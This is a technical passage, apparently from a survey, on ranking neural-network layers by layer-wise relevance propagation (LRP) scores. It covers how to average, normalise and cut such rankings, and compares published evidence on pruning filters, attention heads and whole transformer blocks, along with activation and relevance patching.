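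The case for ranking layers by relevance is strongest for residual networks. One block can have more branch relevance than its neighbour even when no relevance is lost between layers, and the difference does not depend on taking absolute values or counting neurons. Under LRP-0, duplicating, padding or splitting the neurons inside a block leaves its branch relevance unchanged, and a block that adds nothing to the residual connection scores zero.

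## Averaging scores over a dataset and choosing a small set of layers

Branch relevance measures a block's contribution to a single prediction, so the ranking of blocks may differ from one input to the next. Choosing a fixed set of layers therefore requires combining the scores from many inputs into one ranking, then deciding how many of the top-ranked layers to keep.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of reference inputs, ideally at random from the kind of data the network will handle.
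2. Run the network on each input and use LRP to pass back the chosen logit, with the same propagation rules every time.
3. Compute a score for each layer, such as its branch relevance.
4. Normalise the scores for each input, so that inputs with large logits don't dominate.
5. Average each layer's scores over the inputs.
6. Rank the layers by their averages.
7. Cut the ranking and keep the layers above the cut.

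Most published recipes of this kind rank inputs or neurons, but *Mix-QViT* (Ranjan and Savakis, 2025) ranks whole layers of vision transformers to decide how precisely to store each one. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the target class and uses a positive-only rule. At each layer, it multiplies the relevance by the gradient, replaces negative products with zero, and takes the mean. Because of the gradient factor, the layers' totals no longer have to be equal, but a mean still favours narrow layers. This may partly explain the low scores of FC2 layers, which take four times as many inputs per position as the high-scoring projection layers.

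The other recipes have different purposes. In *Explainability*, Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021) look for the measurements that best reveal faults in a chemical plant. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) study which on-screen objects matter to networks that learn to play video games. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) search a language model for neurons that matter more to one language than to others. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) present DeepImportance, the oldest of these recipes, which checks whether a set of test inputs exercises a network's most important neurons.

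| Recipe | What it ranks | How it combines inputs | How it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranjan and Savakis | Layers | Mean over 256 images | More bits for higher scores, within a size limit |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Input variables | Signed mean over correctly classified samples | Fraction of the highest score |
| Beylier and colleagues | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Selects neurons separately for each of 50 inputs, then averages the results | Smallest set with at least 90% of the relevance |
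| Le and Li | Neurons in the fully connected networks | Aggregates over tokens, then measures how the relevance varies over texts | Threshold or fixed number |
| Gerasimou and colleagues | Neurons in one layer, chosen in advance | Sum over the training inputs | Top 6, 8, 10 or 12 |

### Normalising before averaging

Suppose we score two blocks, A and B, on three inputs with logits of 20, 2 and 1. Each share in the table is the block's branch relevance divided by that input's logit.

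| | Logit | A's share | B's share | A's relevance | B's relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12 | 6 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.43 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

A ranks first by average raw relevance, but B ranks first by average share and has the larger share for two of the three inputs. Averaging raw relevance is equivalent to weighting each input's shares by its logit, and here the first input gets 20/23, or 87%, of the weight.

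A large logit doesn't necessarily mean a confident prediction, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A logit of 20 with a rival at 19.5 gives a much less confident prediction than a logit of 2 with a rival at −5. Gerasimou and colleagues add up raw relevance in their DeepImportance experiments, which gives more weight to inputs with larger logits even when the predictions are less confident. They mention normalised relevance as an alternative.

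Dividing by the logit can produce very large shares when the logit is close to zero. If two blocks have branch relevances of 0.5 and −0.4 and the logit is 0.01, their shares are 50 and −40, and this one input can outweigh hundreds of others. A negative logit would also reverse the signs. It is safer to divide by the sum of the absolute branch relevances of all the blocks for that input. With only these two blocks, the results would be 0.56 and −0.44.

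Normalisation gives images equal weight only if it is applied to each image's scores before averaging. Ranjan and Savakis normalise after averaging, dividing each layer's average by the total over all layers, which makes the scores add up to 1 but cannot change their order. Starting the propagation from 1 instead of the logit keeps images with large logits from dominating, but the gradients can still be much larger for some images than for others, which gives those images more weight in the average.

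### Which inputs to include

When a network misclassifies an input, the relevance of the predicted class explains the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues average only over samples that the network classified correctly. This makes sense for finding what supports correct predictions, and in an accurate network it changes the average very little. But someone building a detector of mistakes would be discarding the cases of interest. Computing separate rankings for correct predictions and errors would at least show whether they differ.

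The mix of classes in the reference set can change which block ranks first. Suppose the set has 900 pictures of cats and 100 of ships. Block X has an average share of 0.4 for cats and 0.1 for ships, and block Y has 0.3 for cats and 0.8 for ships. Averaging over all the pictures gives X 0.37 and Y 0.35, so X ranks first. Averaging within each class and then over the two classes gives X 0.25 and Y 0.55, so Y ranks first. The first ranking suits a network that will mostly be given pictures of cats, and the second gives both classes equal weight.

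Someone who needs the network for only a few classes can restrict the reference set to those classes. This is common in pruning. For example, *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) describes ranking filters by their summed relevance over a small number of images from the specific task. Such a ranking may not hold for other tasks.

Comparing two networks, or one network at different stages of training, is easier with a fixed set of inputs, because any difference in the results must then come from the networks. Beylier and colleagues built their set by taking three inputs from each of ten trained and ten untrained networks, then keeping 50 of the 60. For the game Breakout, they also generated new inputs for each measurement. The overall patterns were similar, but for two of the four learning algorithms, the relevance assigned to some objects differed at certain points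 in training.

Averaging scores for a language model also requires deciding what counts as one input. Branch relevance is a sum over token positions, and taking a mean instead would give the same block a lower score in a longer text. Several predictions from the same document are likely to resemble one another, so it is safer to average within each document first.

### Signs, means and medians

For choosing which layers to keep or read, the average absolute share is usually better than the signed average, because it measures how much a block affects the explained answers in either direction. The signed average measures whether the block supports those answers on balance, so positive and negative shares can cancel. For example, if a block has a share of 0.3 for half the inputs and −0.3 for the other half, its signed average is 0, the same as for a block that does nothing, but its average absolute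 share is 0.3.

A drawback of averaging absolute values is that random errors no longer cancel. If a block's share is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, its signed average approaches 0 as the number of inputs grows, but its absolute average approaches 0.08. Blocks with noisy relevance therefore move up the ranking. Reporting both averages shows which blocks rank high because their shares vary around zero.

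Agarwal and colleagues take the signed mean of relevance for ordinary variables, but use absolute values when they add up a variable's relevance over several time steps. They then remove every variable that scores below a positive threshold. With signed means, this would also remove a variable that consistently and strongly counted against the class.

A few extreme inputs can strongly affect the mean, even after normalisation. The median avoids this problem, but it can miss a block that matters for only a minority of inputs. If a block has a share of 0.9 for a tenth of the inputs and 0 for the rest, its mean is 0.09 and its median is 0. A third option is to rank the blocks separately for each input and average the ranks. In the example with three logits, A's average rank is 1.67 and B's is 1.33, so B comes first, as it does by median share. Average ranks ignore the size of the differences,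 so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

Le and Li replace the average with kurtosis, which measures how far a distribution is dominated by rare extreme values. For a neuron with relevance R, mean μ and standard deviation σ over the texts in one language, it is

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where E is the average over texts. A neuron with a relevance of 1 for one text in ten and 0 for the others has a kurtosis of about 8.1. If the relevance is 1 for half the texts, the kurtosis is only 1. Multiplying all the relevances by a thousandth changes neither figure, so a neuron with hardly any relevance can come first.

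Le and Li select neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others, then set their outputs to zero to check whether the model gets worse in that language. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 0.372 to 0.223, while zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced it to 0.360. Zeroing the Chinese neurons had less effect than zeroing random ones, reducing accuracy on a Chinese test from 0.347 to 0.331, compared with 0.317 for random neurons. Kurtosis may help find specialised neurons, but it is a poor basis for ranking layers by importance, because a layer with large and steady relevance on every input would rank low. The published scores could not be used to rank layers in any case, because Le and Li normalise them within each layer.

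### How many inputs are enough

With independently chosen inputs, the random error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs. Halving the error takes four times as many. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* uses Hoeffding's inequality to turn this into a sample size. If a score always lies within a range of width w, its average will be within t of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ when

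m ≥ (w² / 2t²) × ln(2/δ)

Binder and colleagues apply this inequality to random variants of a single image, such as changes in colour, but it also holds for inputs drawn independently from a dataset. With the positive-only rule and a starting value of 1, branch relevance lies between 0 and 1. Estimating one block's mean relevance to within 0.05 with 95% probability then requires 738 inputs. Dividing δ, the allowed probability of a larger error, by 32 gives the same guarantee for 32 blocks at once and raises the number to 1,431.

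These numbers are conservative because the inequality must hold even for the worst possible distribution. With other rules, they can be too large to be practical. For the alpha-beta rule with β = 1 and a network of only three layers, the limit on the range is 48, and one score requires about 1.7 million examples.

To rank one layer above another, the difference between their average scores should be large compared with its random error. Both layers have scores for the same inputs, so one can subtract them input by input. Suppose the difference averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.2 over the inputs. With 256 inputs, the standard error is 0.2/√256 = 0.0125, so the average difference is only 1.6 times its standard error. With 400 inputs it would be twice the standard error, a common rough threshold for treating a difference as real.

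To check the ranking as a whole, one can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many inputs as before from the reference set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average, rank and cut again.
3. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and count how often each layer makes the cut.

This takes little computation because it reuses each input's scores instead of running LRP again. For the three logits, the result can be calculated exactly from the 27 equally likely ways to draw three inputs in order. Using averaged shares, B ranks first in the 20 draws (74%) where the first input appears at most once. Using raw averages, A ranks first in the 19 draws (70%) where the first input appears at least once. Neither ranking is very stable, as expected with three inputs.

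Published tests suggest that fairly small reference sets can be enough, but none of them repeats a ranking of whole layers with different samples. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) compares the neurons LRP selects using 10 reference samples per class with those it selects using 1 to 200. Agreement, averaged over 1,225 pairs of random seeds, was highest at 5 or 10 samples. These were toy models, so a large network may well need more. Beylier and colleagues varied the number of inputs from 5 to 200 and found that the values changed but the overall pattern stayed consistent, even with few inputs.

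Ranjan and Savakis provide the most direct evidence on how the number of images affects layer scores. They used the scores to assign precision in two models. Computing the scores from 256 images instead of 50,000, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy from 74.62% to 74.43% for DeiT-Small and from 81.57% to 81.16% for Swin-Small. The ranking may have changed more than accuracy did, because swapping two layers with similar scores could have little effect on accuracy.

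A ranking that stays the same when the dataset is resampled can still be worthless. Under the positive-only rule, for example, the mean relevance per neuron in a plain network without leakage depends only on the width of the layer, so every resample gives the same order. Resampling only tests whether the ranking depends on the choice of inputs, so it makes sense to also repeat the ranking with another reasonable propagation rule and to treat layers that change places as tied.

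### Where to cut the ranking

Suppose that six layers have average scores of 0.30, 0.28, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 1.

| Rule | Layers kept |
|---|---|
| Top 2 | First and second |
| At least half the highest score | First three |
| At least 1% of the highest score | All six |
| Smallest set with at least 80% of the total | First four |

The top-k rule suits a fixed budget, such as when a detector can read only two layers. Gerasimou and colleagues use it in DeepImportance to keep testing manageable. They divide each selected neuron's activations into clusters and count how many combinations of clusters the test inputs cover. If all 84 neurons in the second-to-last layer of one of their networks had two clusters each, there would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations, so they select at most 12 neurons. The rule's weakness is that k is chosen without regard to the scores. Keeping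 four of the six layers would separate 0.12 from 0.10, and that order could easily change with new inputs. Keeping the top two is safer because the gap between the second and third scores, 0.28 and 0.15, is wider.

A threshold lets the number of chosen layers vary. Agarwal and colleagues use one to select input variables, starting at 1% of the highest average relevance and adjusting it using validation data. They remove the variables below the threshold, retrain the network, recompute the relevances, and repeat. On a standard simulation of a chemical plant, this reduced 52 variables to 30 and then to 24, while fault detection accuracy rose from 91.55% to 93% and then 93.23%. The sizes of the network's hidden layers also changed, which may explain some of the gain. Their description is inconsistent about whether the relevances came from training or test data. If test data helped choose the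 variables, the reported accuracy is too optimistic. Ranking layers on one set of inputs and evaluating the choice on another avoids this problem.

The cumulative rule keeps the smallest set of layers whose scores reach a given share of the total. It keeps more layers when the scores are more even. With 32 equal scores, an 80% rule would keep 26 layers. Beylier and colleagues apply a 90% version to the 512 neurons of a hidden layer, separately for each input. Selecting layers this way may give a different set for each input, so it doesn't directly produce a fixed set, but one could count how often each layer is selected.

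The cumulative rule works properly only when no score is negative. If two neurons have relevances of 5 and −2, the total is 3, and the first neuron has 167% of it. Beylier and colleagues avoid this problem for the video games by using the positive-only rule, but in another experiment they use the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, which can produce negative relevance. Branch relevance also counts some routes more than once, so keeping blocks with 80% of the summed scores doesn't necessarily keep 80% of the prediction.

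Layers can also differ in how much memory and computation they need. Ranjan and Savakis give each layer between 2 and 6 bits per number, choosing the bits that maximise the sum of importance times bits within limits on the model's size and computation. Because each extra bit in a given layer adds the same amount to the sum, maximising it tends to favour extreme choices. In DeiT-Small, this gave 6 bits to some types of layer and only 2 to others. With one quantisation method, accuracy fell to 1.50%, compared with 70.78% when every layer had 4 bits. With another, it fell to 36.41%, compared with 74.99%.

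They then added a penalty based on how much the model's loss changed when they stored each type of layer at different precisions, which raised accuracy to 74.40% and 76.20%. The penalty alone gave 0.37% and 11.39%, so the relevance scores did contribute. But a high rank alone was not enough to determine how much precision a layer needed, or how little the others needed.

*LRP-QViT* (2024), an earlier version of the method, averages the layer scores over 50,000 training images. It gives the first two blocks extra precision regardless of their scores, because early blocks are sensitive to small changes, and uses the scores to help decide where to use fewer bits in the other blocks. This raised DeiT-Small's accuracy from 70.78% to 72.82%. The experiment did not test using fewer bits in randomly chosen layers, so the extra precision in the first two blocks may explain the whole gain.

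### Avoiding near-duplicates

All these cuts treat each layer separately. In the example with six scores, the top two layers might hold almost the same information, and a detector that uses both would gain little from the second. This could well happen in residual networks, where each block adds to the numbers it receives, so neighbouring layers often have similar activations.

One solution is to choose layers one at a time and penalise those that resemble the layers already chosen. After taking the layer with the highest score, one computes for each remaining layer

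adjusted score = score − λ × (highest similarity to a chosen layer)

and takes the layer with the highest result. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the first layer has a similarity of 0.95 to the second and 0.4 to each of the others. With λ = 0.3, the second layer gets 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.95 = −0.005, and the third gets 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.03. The procedure therefore picks the first and third layers. With λ = 0.2, the results are 0.09 and 0.07, so it picks the first and second after all. The switch happens at about λ = 0.24.

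Multiplying each score by 1 minus the similarity avoids the need to choose λ. The second layer then gets 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.014, and the third gets 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. An exact copy of a chosen layer gets zero, although its relevance score alone wouldn't show that it is redundant. This is still a rule of thumb, which assumes that a similarity of 0.95 makes 95% of a layer's score redundant.

The measure of similarity should use the same activations that the detector will read. If the detector reads the running total after each block, comparing only what the blocks add would understate the overlap between layers. A simple method is to compute how similar each layer's activations are for every pair of reference inputs, and then correlate these similarities between layers. Correlating the layers' relevance scores would not measure this overlap, because two layers might both have high relevance for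 blurred photographs, for example, while containing different information about them.

Similarity is a less reliable guide for pruning, because a layer that barely changes its input may add little to a detector but still be necessary to the network, as layer 16 is in OLMo.

Near-duplicate layers also make the bootstrap results harder to interpret. If two similar layers have almost equal scores and there is room to select only one, each may be selected in about half the resamples. Neither would look like a reliable choice, even though the set almost always includes one of them. It can help to group very similar layers before counting selections.

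How much computation a ranking saves depends on the method it replaces. There are 4,960 ways to choose three layers from 32, and 201,376 ways to choose five. If training a detector took one minute, trying every set of three would take about 83 hours. Adding one layer at a time according to the detector's accuracy would take 32 + 31 + 30 = 93 training runs, but could miss the best set. Choosing layers by relevance ranking with a similarity penalty requires no training runs, only a few hundred LRP explanations and 496 comparisons between pairs of layers, using activations the network has already computed.

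There are only 4,960 possible sets of three layers, so a computer can calculate the summed score and similarity penalty for every set almost instantly instead of choosing layers one at a time. This finds the best set according to the formula, but only training and testing a detector can show whether those layers are useful.

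## Whether low-ranked layers can be removed

The natural way to test a ranking for pruning is to remove the lowest-ranked components and measure how well the network still performs. Researchers have done this with LRP, but mostly for parts of layers, such as filters, neurons and attention heads. Most of the evidence on removing whole layers comes from studies that ranked them with other scores.

### Removing filters, neurons and attention heads

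*Pruning by Explaining* was the first work to use LRP for pruning image networks. The researchers scored every convolutional filter with the positive-only rule, starting with a relevance of 1 at the correct class's output. They then removed the 5% of filters with the lowest scores and repeated the process. For comparison, they also ranked filters by weight size, by gradient size, and by the Taylor criterion, which estimates how much removing a filter would change the loss (the measure of error used in training). The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, a residual network, when they retrained it after each step.

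| Dataset and share of filters removed | Unpruned | LRP | Weights | Taylor | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 15, 55% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 78.7% |
| Event 8, 55% | 96.2% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Cats & Dogs, 60% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 93.1% |

On VGG-16, LRP beat the next-best score by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the same datasets. Its lead was much larger in a test that used ten images from each of three classes and no retraining. On ResNet-18, LRP was up to 61.8 points ahead of the Taylor criterion.

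Low relevance is therefore a useful sign that a filter can be removed, but the lowest-ranked filters aren't necessarily the least important. The researchers also removed a third of the neurons from small networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. Ranking neurons by LRP and ranking them by weight size both preserved the networks' decisions well, but the two methods removed very different neurons. The first 250 neurons to be removed under each method overlapped by between 0.2% and 9.8%, depending on the dataset, compared with an average of 8.3% for two random sets of 250. A network can have many removable sets of neurons, so if it still works after losing one set, that is weak evidence for the ranking used to choose that set.

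In VGG-16, pruning with LRP removed more filters from the upper layers, while pruning with the Taylor and gradient criteria removed more from the lower ones. The researchers point out that early layers detect generic features such as edges, which many tasks need. A simpler explanation is that wider layers divide the same total relevance among more filters. VGG-16 has 64 filters in its lowest convolutional layers and 512 in its highest, so the average filter near the top has about an eighth as much relevance as one near the bottom.

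Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, looked for propagation rules that work better for pruning. Their networks only had to distinguish three ImageNet classes. They computed the relevances from ten images per class and did not retrain the networks. The table shows how much of each network they could remove while keeping 95% of its original accuracy, with a margin of about 3 points.

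| Components removed | Best LRP rules | LRP rules known for good heatmaps | Positive-only LRP | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26% | 23% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| ResNet-18, filters | 41% | 40% | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45% | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| Vision transformer, neurons | 57% | 51% | 48% | 33% | 26% |
| Vision transformer, attention heads | 66% | 51% | 44% | 39% | 47% |

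The results depended heavily on the propagation rule. For attention heads, the positive-only rule did no better than random removal, while the best rules did much better. The rules that produce good heatmaps did nearly as well as the best rules on the residual networks but clearly worse on the transformer.

Using the epsilon rule in every layer gave the best or nearly the best results for all the convolutional networks. Its ε was only 10⁻⁶, so it is almost the same as LRP-0, which in a ReLU network equals activation times gradient. Heatmaps made this way are noisy, but Hatefi and colleagues suggest that adding up relevance over a whole filter removes much of the noise. A more direct reason to expect good results is that activation times gradient is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the activation to zero, which is how they pruned. The Taylor criterion has the same form, so its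 weak results in the earlier study are puzzling. They may be because it uses the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero whenever the network is confident and correct.

Removing the components with relevance near zero first worked better than starting with those whose relevance was most negative. This supports ranking components by absolute relevance when the aim is to leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

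These results depend on the task being easy. When the networks had to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 could lose only a few percent of their filters before accuracy fell, and the vision transformer could lose about 20% of its neurons or heads. Many of the filters that seemed useless for three classes were presumably needed for the others.

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) use LRP to shrink language models and to find the components behind particular behaviours. Other methods don't use LRP. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) describes masking one attention head at a time and measuring how much the loss rises. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*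 (2022) describes a method that ranks neurons only within their own layer and removes the same share from each layer, so it doesn't need to compare layers.

Pruning can also fail because the scores are computed for the wrong output. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Scores for the answer token are a poor guide to what the reasoning depended on, because this target, though the obvious choice, has saturated by the time the model reaches it. Pruning by these scores ruined the models' reasoning accuracy but hardly changed their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict ordinary text. The effects of single neurons also tended to cancel out, so the researchers could not locate importance in groups smaller than about 100 neurons.

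Successfully pruning filters does not mean that whole layers can be removed. A layer might contain hundreds of useless filters and a few that the network needs. Removing the layer would also remove those few, which filter pruning would keep.

### Removing whole layers from object detectors

Shukla and Tapas (2026), in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, ranked whole convolutional layers in networks that locate objects in photographs. They discuss LRP as related work, but their score is a different one, which they call SHAP-inspired after another attribution method. For each layer, they compute

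score = average over images of Σᵢ |aᵢ × ∂L/∂aᵢ|

where the aᵢ are the layer's activations and L is the loss. In a ReLU network, putting a logit in place of the loss would turn this sum into the absolute total of the LRP-0 relevances. It would then rank layers largely by how much opposing relevance they contain.

Shukla and Tapas set all the weights in the lowest-scoring 5% of layers to zero and did not retrain. In a network with 53 convolutional layers, such as ResNet-50, 5% is two or three layers. They compared this only with removing the layers whose weights had the smallest total size. They describe tests on seven detectors but give results for five. The table shows mean average precision on the COCO 2017 validation images, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds objects and draws boxes around them.

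| Detector | Unpruned | Pruned by weights | Pruned by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.147 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.152 | 0.155 | 0.148 |
| RetinaNet | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.151 |

Pruning by attribution did worse than pruning by weight size on four of the five detectors. Shukla and Tapas nevertheless conclude that it gives a better trade-off between accuracy and speed. Their main example is ShuffleNetV2, which ran 10% faster after pruning by attribution and 13.7% slower after pruning by weight size. But they acknowledge that setting weights to zero doesn't remove any calculations, and it is therefore hard to see why the speed should change much. MobileNetV2 ran more than twice as fast after either kind of pruning, which suggests that something else affected the timings.

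The accuracy results are not strong evidence against attribution either. The two methods differ by at most 0.007, and without a random baseline we can't tell whether either ranking was informative. Removing 10% or more of the layers caused substantial losses in a preliminary test. The losses at 5% were probably small partly because these networks have other paths around many of their layers.

### Measuring what it costs to remove a block

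Transformers allow a cleaner test because every block has a residual connection around it. Hinostroza and colleagues remove one block at a time and compute

score = 1 − max(accuracy without the block − chance, 0) / max(full accuracy − chance, 0)

where chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-choice questions correctly, and 47% without a certain block. The block's score is then 1 − 22/55 = 0.6. A score of 0 means that removing the block changes nothing, and a score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing. If the model improves without the block, the score is negative.

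Hinostroza and colleagues used the change in accuracy to check a popular shortcut for rating a block's importance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the block's input and output. A block that barely changes the direction of its input is rated unimportant. They compared the two measures on ten tasks and the 28 middle blocks of three language models. The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo, where −1 would be a perfect match.

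The paper also reports that the cosine ranking put blocks in the wrong place in 93.8% of cases. This overstates how poor the ranking is, because even a good ranking of 28 blocks will rarely get the exact places right. A random order would be wrong in 27 out of 28 cases on average, or 96.4%. A more informative figure is the 53.6% of placements that were wrong by a substantial margin.

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that for any labelled dataset of distinct inputs, one can build a transformer that gets every answer right, but every answer wrong once its lowest-scoring block is removed. A small version of their construction needs only three numbers: the logits of two classes and a third number that does not affect the answer.

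| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After block A, which adds 10 to the unused number | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| After block B, which adds 1 to class 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After block C, which adds ten times class 1's value to class 1 and subtracts 10 from the unused number | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Block B has a cosine score of 0.005, compared with about 0.9 for A and C. But removing B leaves block C with nothing to amplify, and the model then predicts class 2.

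Branch relevance gives the correct result in this case. LRP assigns 10 of class 1's logit of 11 to block C and 1 to the residual connection around it. It then passes both amounts back to the 1 that block B added, so B has a branch relevance of 11 and A has 0. Removing A, B or C lowers the logit by 0, 11 or 10, which matches the branch relevances exactly because each block is linear for this input. Hinostroza and colleagues did not test LRP, so the example shows only that branch relevance avoids this mistake.

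The nearest relative of LRP in their experiments was another Taylor score, which multiplies each weight by its gradient and adds up the absolute values. They used each score to remove 25% of Llama 3 8B, choosing what to remove separately for each of eight tasks. The average accuracy was

- 70.0% for the unpruned model,
- 67.5% with their own score,
- 59.5% with the cosine score,
- 52.4% with the Taylor score.

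This result is a reason to doubt that gradient-based scores work on whole layers. But it does not directly test branch relevance, which is signed, so opposing effects within a block can cancel.

Although their own score had the advantage of measuring the same thing as the final test, it did poorly when the data changed. When they chose the blocks using C4, a collection of general web text, average accuracy on the eight tasks fell to 50.2%, compared with 59.7% for the cosine score. A block's importance also varied a lot between tasks. Removing block 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on mathematical problems but by about 1% on programming tasks. Removing block 23 of Mistral improved its accuracy on the mathematical problems by about 25% and reduced it on the programming tasks by about 6%. If measured importance depends this much on the data, a relevance ranking from one dataset is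 unlikely to suit every use of the model.

### Ranking once or after every removal

The simplest way to use a ranking is to compute it once and remove all the lowest-ranked blocks together. Another is to remove the lowest-ranked block, rank the rest again, and repeat. Hinostroza and colleagues compared the two on Mistral, using their accuracy score on mathematical problems to choose a quarter of the blocks to remove. The pruned model had an accuracy of 0.22 with a single ranking and 0.44 with repeated ranking.

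They also tried both approaches on Llama 3 8B. Averaging their results over the eight tasks gives:

| Score | Ranked once | Ranked after every removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on removal | 60.6% | 67.5% |
| Cosine | 59.9% | 59.5% |
| Taylor | 49.0% | 52.4% |

When blocks were ranked only once, ranking them by the accuracy lost on removal was hardly better than using the cosine shortcut. Almost all of its advantage came from measuring that loss again after each removal. Repeated ranking raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 52.2% to 84.0%, but did slightly worse than the single ranking on three of the eight tasks. Hinostroza and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a single ranking can match or beat repeated ranking. The choice between ranking once and ranking repeatedly seems to matter most for scores that depend on how blocks interact.

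Ranking the layers again with LRP means rerunning it on the pruned network, which should take relatively little computation. To remove eight of 32 blocks one at a time, the accuracy method tests the model 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 times on the whole dataset, while LRP needs only eight rounds of one forward and one backward pass per example. However, a method that needs fewer passes can still take longer to run. The Taylor score also needs only one backward pass per example, but pruning with it took 10.4 hours on average, compared with 4.6 hours for the accuracy score and nine minutes for the cosine score.

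Retraining can hide the difference between good and bad rankings. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned Llama models on each task's training data, with the following average results.

| Blocks chosen by | 25% removed | 25% removed, retrained | 50% removed | 50% removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on removal | 67.5% | 73.2% | 50.5% | 60.9% |
| Cosine | 59.5% | 72.6% | 34.8% | 53.6% |
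| Random | 37.5% | 62.7% | 29.6% | 46.9% |

With 25% of the layers removed, retraining shrank the gap between the accuracy and cosine scores from 8 points to less than 1. The numbers after retraining are slightly too high because the researchers used the test results to choose the best checkpoint. Someone who plans to retrain may not need a very good ranking, but anyone testing whether relevance predicts the effect of removal should compare the networks before retraining.

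### Swapping activations instead of removing them

Activation patching is a less disruptive test than removal. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a component's activations from one run into the other, and record how the output changes. Because the component produced the replacement values itself, patching avoids some of the problems with zeroing.

The drawback is that every component or connection needs its own run. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives a count of 32,491 connections for GPT-2 small, a model that is tiny by current standards. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component has the activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the other, the estimate is

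change in output ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂f/∂a

In deep and very nonlinear networks, the gradient makes this estimate noisy. *RelP* (relevance patching) therefore replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient, c, which is the component's relevance per unit of activation. The estimate becomes (a′ − a) × c.

For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 and a relevance of 2, so c is 2 / 4 = 0.5. If its activation on the other prompt is 1, the predicted change is (1 − 4) × 0.5 = −1.5. If the replacement is 0, the predicted change is −2, which is the neuron's relevance with the sign reversed. Ordinary relevance is therefore equivalent, apart from the sign, to relevance patching with a replacement of zero. The sum of the estimates for all of a block's outputs is the predicted change for the whole block, which one can check by patching it.

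Even a perfect match in such a check wouldn't prove that low-ranked blocks can be removed, because patching is good for finding what distinguishes two prompts, not what a model needs to function. If a block performs the same essential computation on both prompts, its activations hardly differ, and swapping them changes almost nothing. That block could still have high relevance, and removing it could ruin the model.

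Fast estimates can also miss components that work together. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that identify the indirect object of a sentence. When attribution patching had to discard most of the model, it dropped some attention heads that contribute by cooperating with others. The researchers used it only to make a shortlist, then chose from that with a slower, more faithful method. They report that this took 46% less time than the baseline methods, with no loss of faithfulness, and kept the cooperating heads. In layer pruning, a relevance ranking could similarly be used to shortlist ten of 32 blocks, for example, and ablations could then be used to choose which to remove.

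### Why relevance and removal can disagree

Relevance computed on the intact model cannot anticipate how removing one layer changes the importance of other layers. McGrath and colleagues found that a later attention layer made up for part of the loss of an earlier one. Hinostroza and colleagues found several changes in importance in Mistral on mathematical problems. Block 31 became less important after they removed block 23, which had been lowering accuracy, and they speculate that block 31 had been correcting for block 23. If so, relevance from the intact model would still credit block 31 with a correction that the pruned model no longer needs. Block 17 went from moderate to high importance as they removed later blocks.

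Zeroing can also produce activations that the network never encountered in training. Suppose that one block adds 10 to the logit for every input, another adds 3, and a bias in the output layer subtracts 10, so the logit is 3. One could delete the first block and add 10 to the bias without changing any prediction. Replacing the block's output with its average, which is also 10, changes nothing either. But the block has a branch relevance of 10 under LRP-0, and zeroing it lowers the logit from 3 to −7, so both measures would mislead someone looking for blocks to remove.

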